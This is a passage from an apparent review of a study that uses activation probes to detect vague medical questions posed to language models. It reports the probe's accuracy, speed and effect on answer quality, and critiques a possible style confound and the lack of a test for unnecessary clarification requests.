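| BioMistral-7B | 0.445 | 0.755 | 1.000 | 26.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

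The probe took about as long as asking the model directly and was 8 to 22 times as fast as semantic entropy. Its lowest AUROC in the main comparison was 0.887, for Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset that Liu and colleagues kept out of training. With only 64 training questions, the probe still did much better than the other methods.

However, an AUROC of almost 1 is suspicious because a language model wrote all the vague questions, while the clear ones came from existing datasets. The probe may have learned to recognise the rewriting model's style or the absence of clinical detail. Testing on another medical dataset doesn't rule this out, because the same procedure produced the vague questions there too. A useful control would be to have the language model rewrite the clear questions without making them vague. On AmbigQA, where people typed both the ambiguous and the clear questions, Staliūnaitė and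 colleagues' similar classifier reached only 0.73. That is still higher than any result in the cross-study table, though the same caution about comparing studies applies.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve answers. When the probe scored a vague question above 0.5, they replaced the question with the clear original, as if the user had supplied the missing details. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points across the four models and three datasets. For Qwen2.5-7B on MedQA, it rose from 48.6% to 59.4%.

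But every question in this test was vague, so the test didn't penalize unnecessary requests for clarification. A detector that flagged everything would have had every question replaced with its clear version. The test therefore shows that clarification helps, but not that the probe triggers it at the right times.

In one example, a user asked how to treat an itchy rash without giving other details, and the probe scored the question 0.82. When the user added that the rash had appeared the day before, after they used a new scented lotion, the score fell to 0.39 and the model answered.

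The method takes little compute to run, but it needs labelled questions and access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models. The labels also determine what the probe learns. If every question with a missing detail is labelled ambiguous, the probe may flag questions whose answer would be the same whatever the user added, because it never compares the answers.
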